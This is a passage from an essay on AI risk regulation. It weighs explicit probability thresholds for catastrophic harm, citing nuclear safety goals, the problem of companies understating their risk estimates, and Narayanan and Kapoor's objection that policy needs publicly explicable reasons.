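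Legislators have thus been willing to specify a number of deaths but not a likelihood. This is understandable, since people can count deaths after an incident but may never agree on how likely it was. Without a stated likelihood, though, companies can't tell from the law how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could publish equally detailed reports, one accepting a 0.01% yearly chance of a catastrophe and the other 1%, and both would comply with California's law as long as they followed their own published rules.

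### Comparison, tuning and public reasons

An explicit limit would let a regulator treat those two developers alike while leaving them free to choose how to meet it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a rule prescribing particular safeguards may lock in measures that turn out to be premature, whereas a developer under a risk threshold can replace an expensive filter with a better one.

The stronger argument for a number is that it lets people without technical knowledge help decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that releases a model accepts some risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to say how much is acceptable. Regulators would have to weigh harms against benefits, decide how far the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Technical knowledge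 of AI does not settle any of these questions. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public before it adopted its safety goals in the 1980s. One goal was that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying suddenly in an accident. People with no knowledge of reactors could have an opinion on whether 0.1% was too much, which would not have been possible if the goal had used a word like "material" instead.

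A limit also gives companies an incentive to lower their estimates. Suppose a regulator bars any AI model from adding more than 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and a company's honest estimate for its new model is 0.9. If the estimate is the product of several factors, the company can bring it down to 0.28 by lowering four of them by a quarter each. An auditor would struggle to prove that any of the four changes was unreasonable, because experts disagree widely about such inputs.

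The regulator could prevent some of this by supplying the inputs that companies know least about, such as the number of people likely to attempt an attack. Each company would then measure what its own model adds, and the regulator would combine the two in the same calculation for every company. Two companies could no longer pass the same test by assuming different numbers of terrorists. The shared figure might still be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make every company's estimate wrong and the limit too strict or too lax for everyone. The estimates would still rank the models consistently. That is a much weaker guarantee than passengers get from the one-in-a-billion rule, and a regulator who adopted such a limit ought to acknowledge the difference.

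In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government acting on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain that probability to the public. They hold that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy places heavy and uneven burdens on people. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would make some people and companies give up a large benefit because of a speculative future risk. They do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts.

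For some kinds of misuse, the government could give the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor demand. An official who wanted to restrict a tool for writing extortion emails could publish police statistics and the results of trials in which office workers received the emails. For an engineered epidemic, the official could publish laboratory trials, but the case for restriction would also depend on how many people would try to cause one. A reasonable person could look at the evidence behind Righetti's figure of 0.03 graduates per million a year and reject the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection succeeds if a burdensome restriction is worthwhile only when that figure is about right. But if the restriction would still be worthwhile at a tenth of the figure, the official could answer most of the people who reject it.

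Removing the number would not make the restriction more legitimate. An official who bans a model because the risk is "unreasonable" still relies on a belief about how many people would misuse it, but gives the public less to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle also puts the whole burden of justification on those who want to restrict. People who live near a reactor are protected by a limit on the danger that others may impose on them, and they don't have to prove that an accident is likely to ask for one. Somebody who thinks the public is entitled to similar protection from AI companies will want reasons for permitting a release as well as for forbidding it.

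Some of those reasons will have to stay secret, because attackers could use them. Nuclear regulators publish a general description of the attacker and show the details to inspectors and operators with security clearance. An AI regulator could publish its limit, its method and all but the sensitive inputs, and have outsiders with clearance check those. The public would have to trust these outsiders about how many attackers there are, but could examine the rest of the calculation itself.
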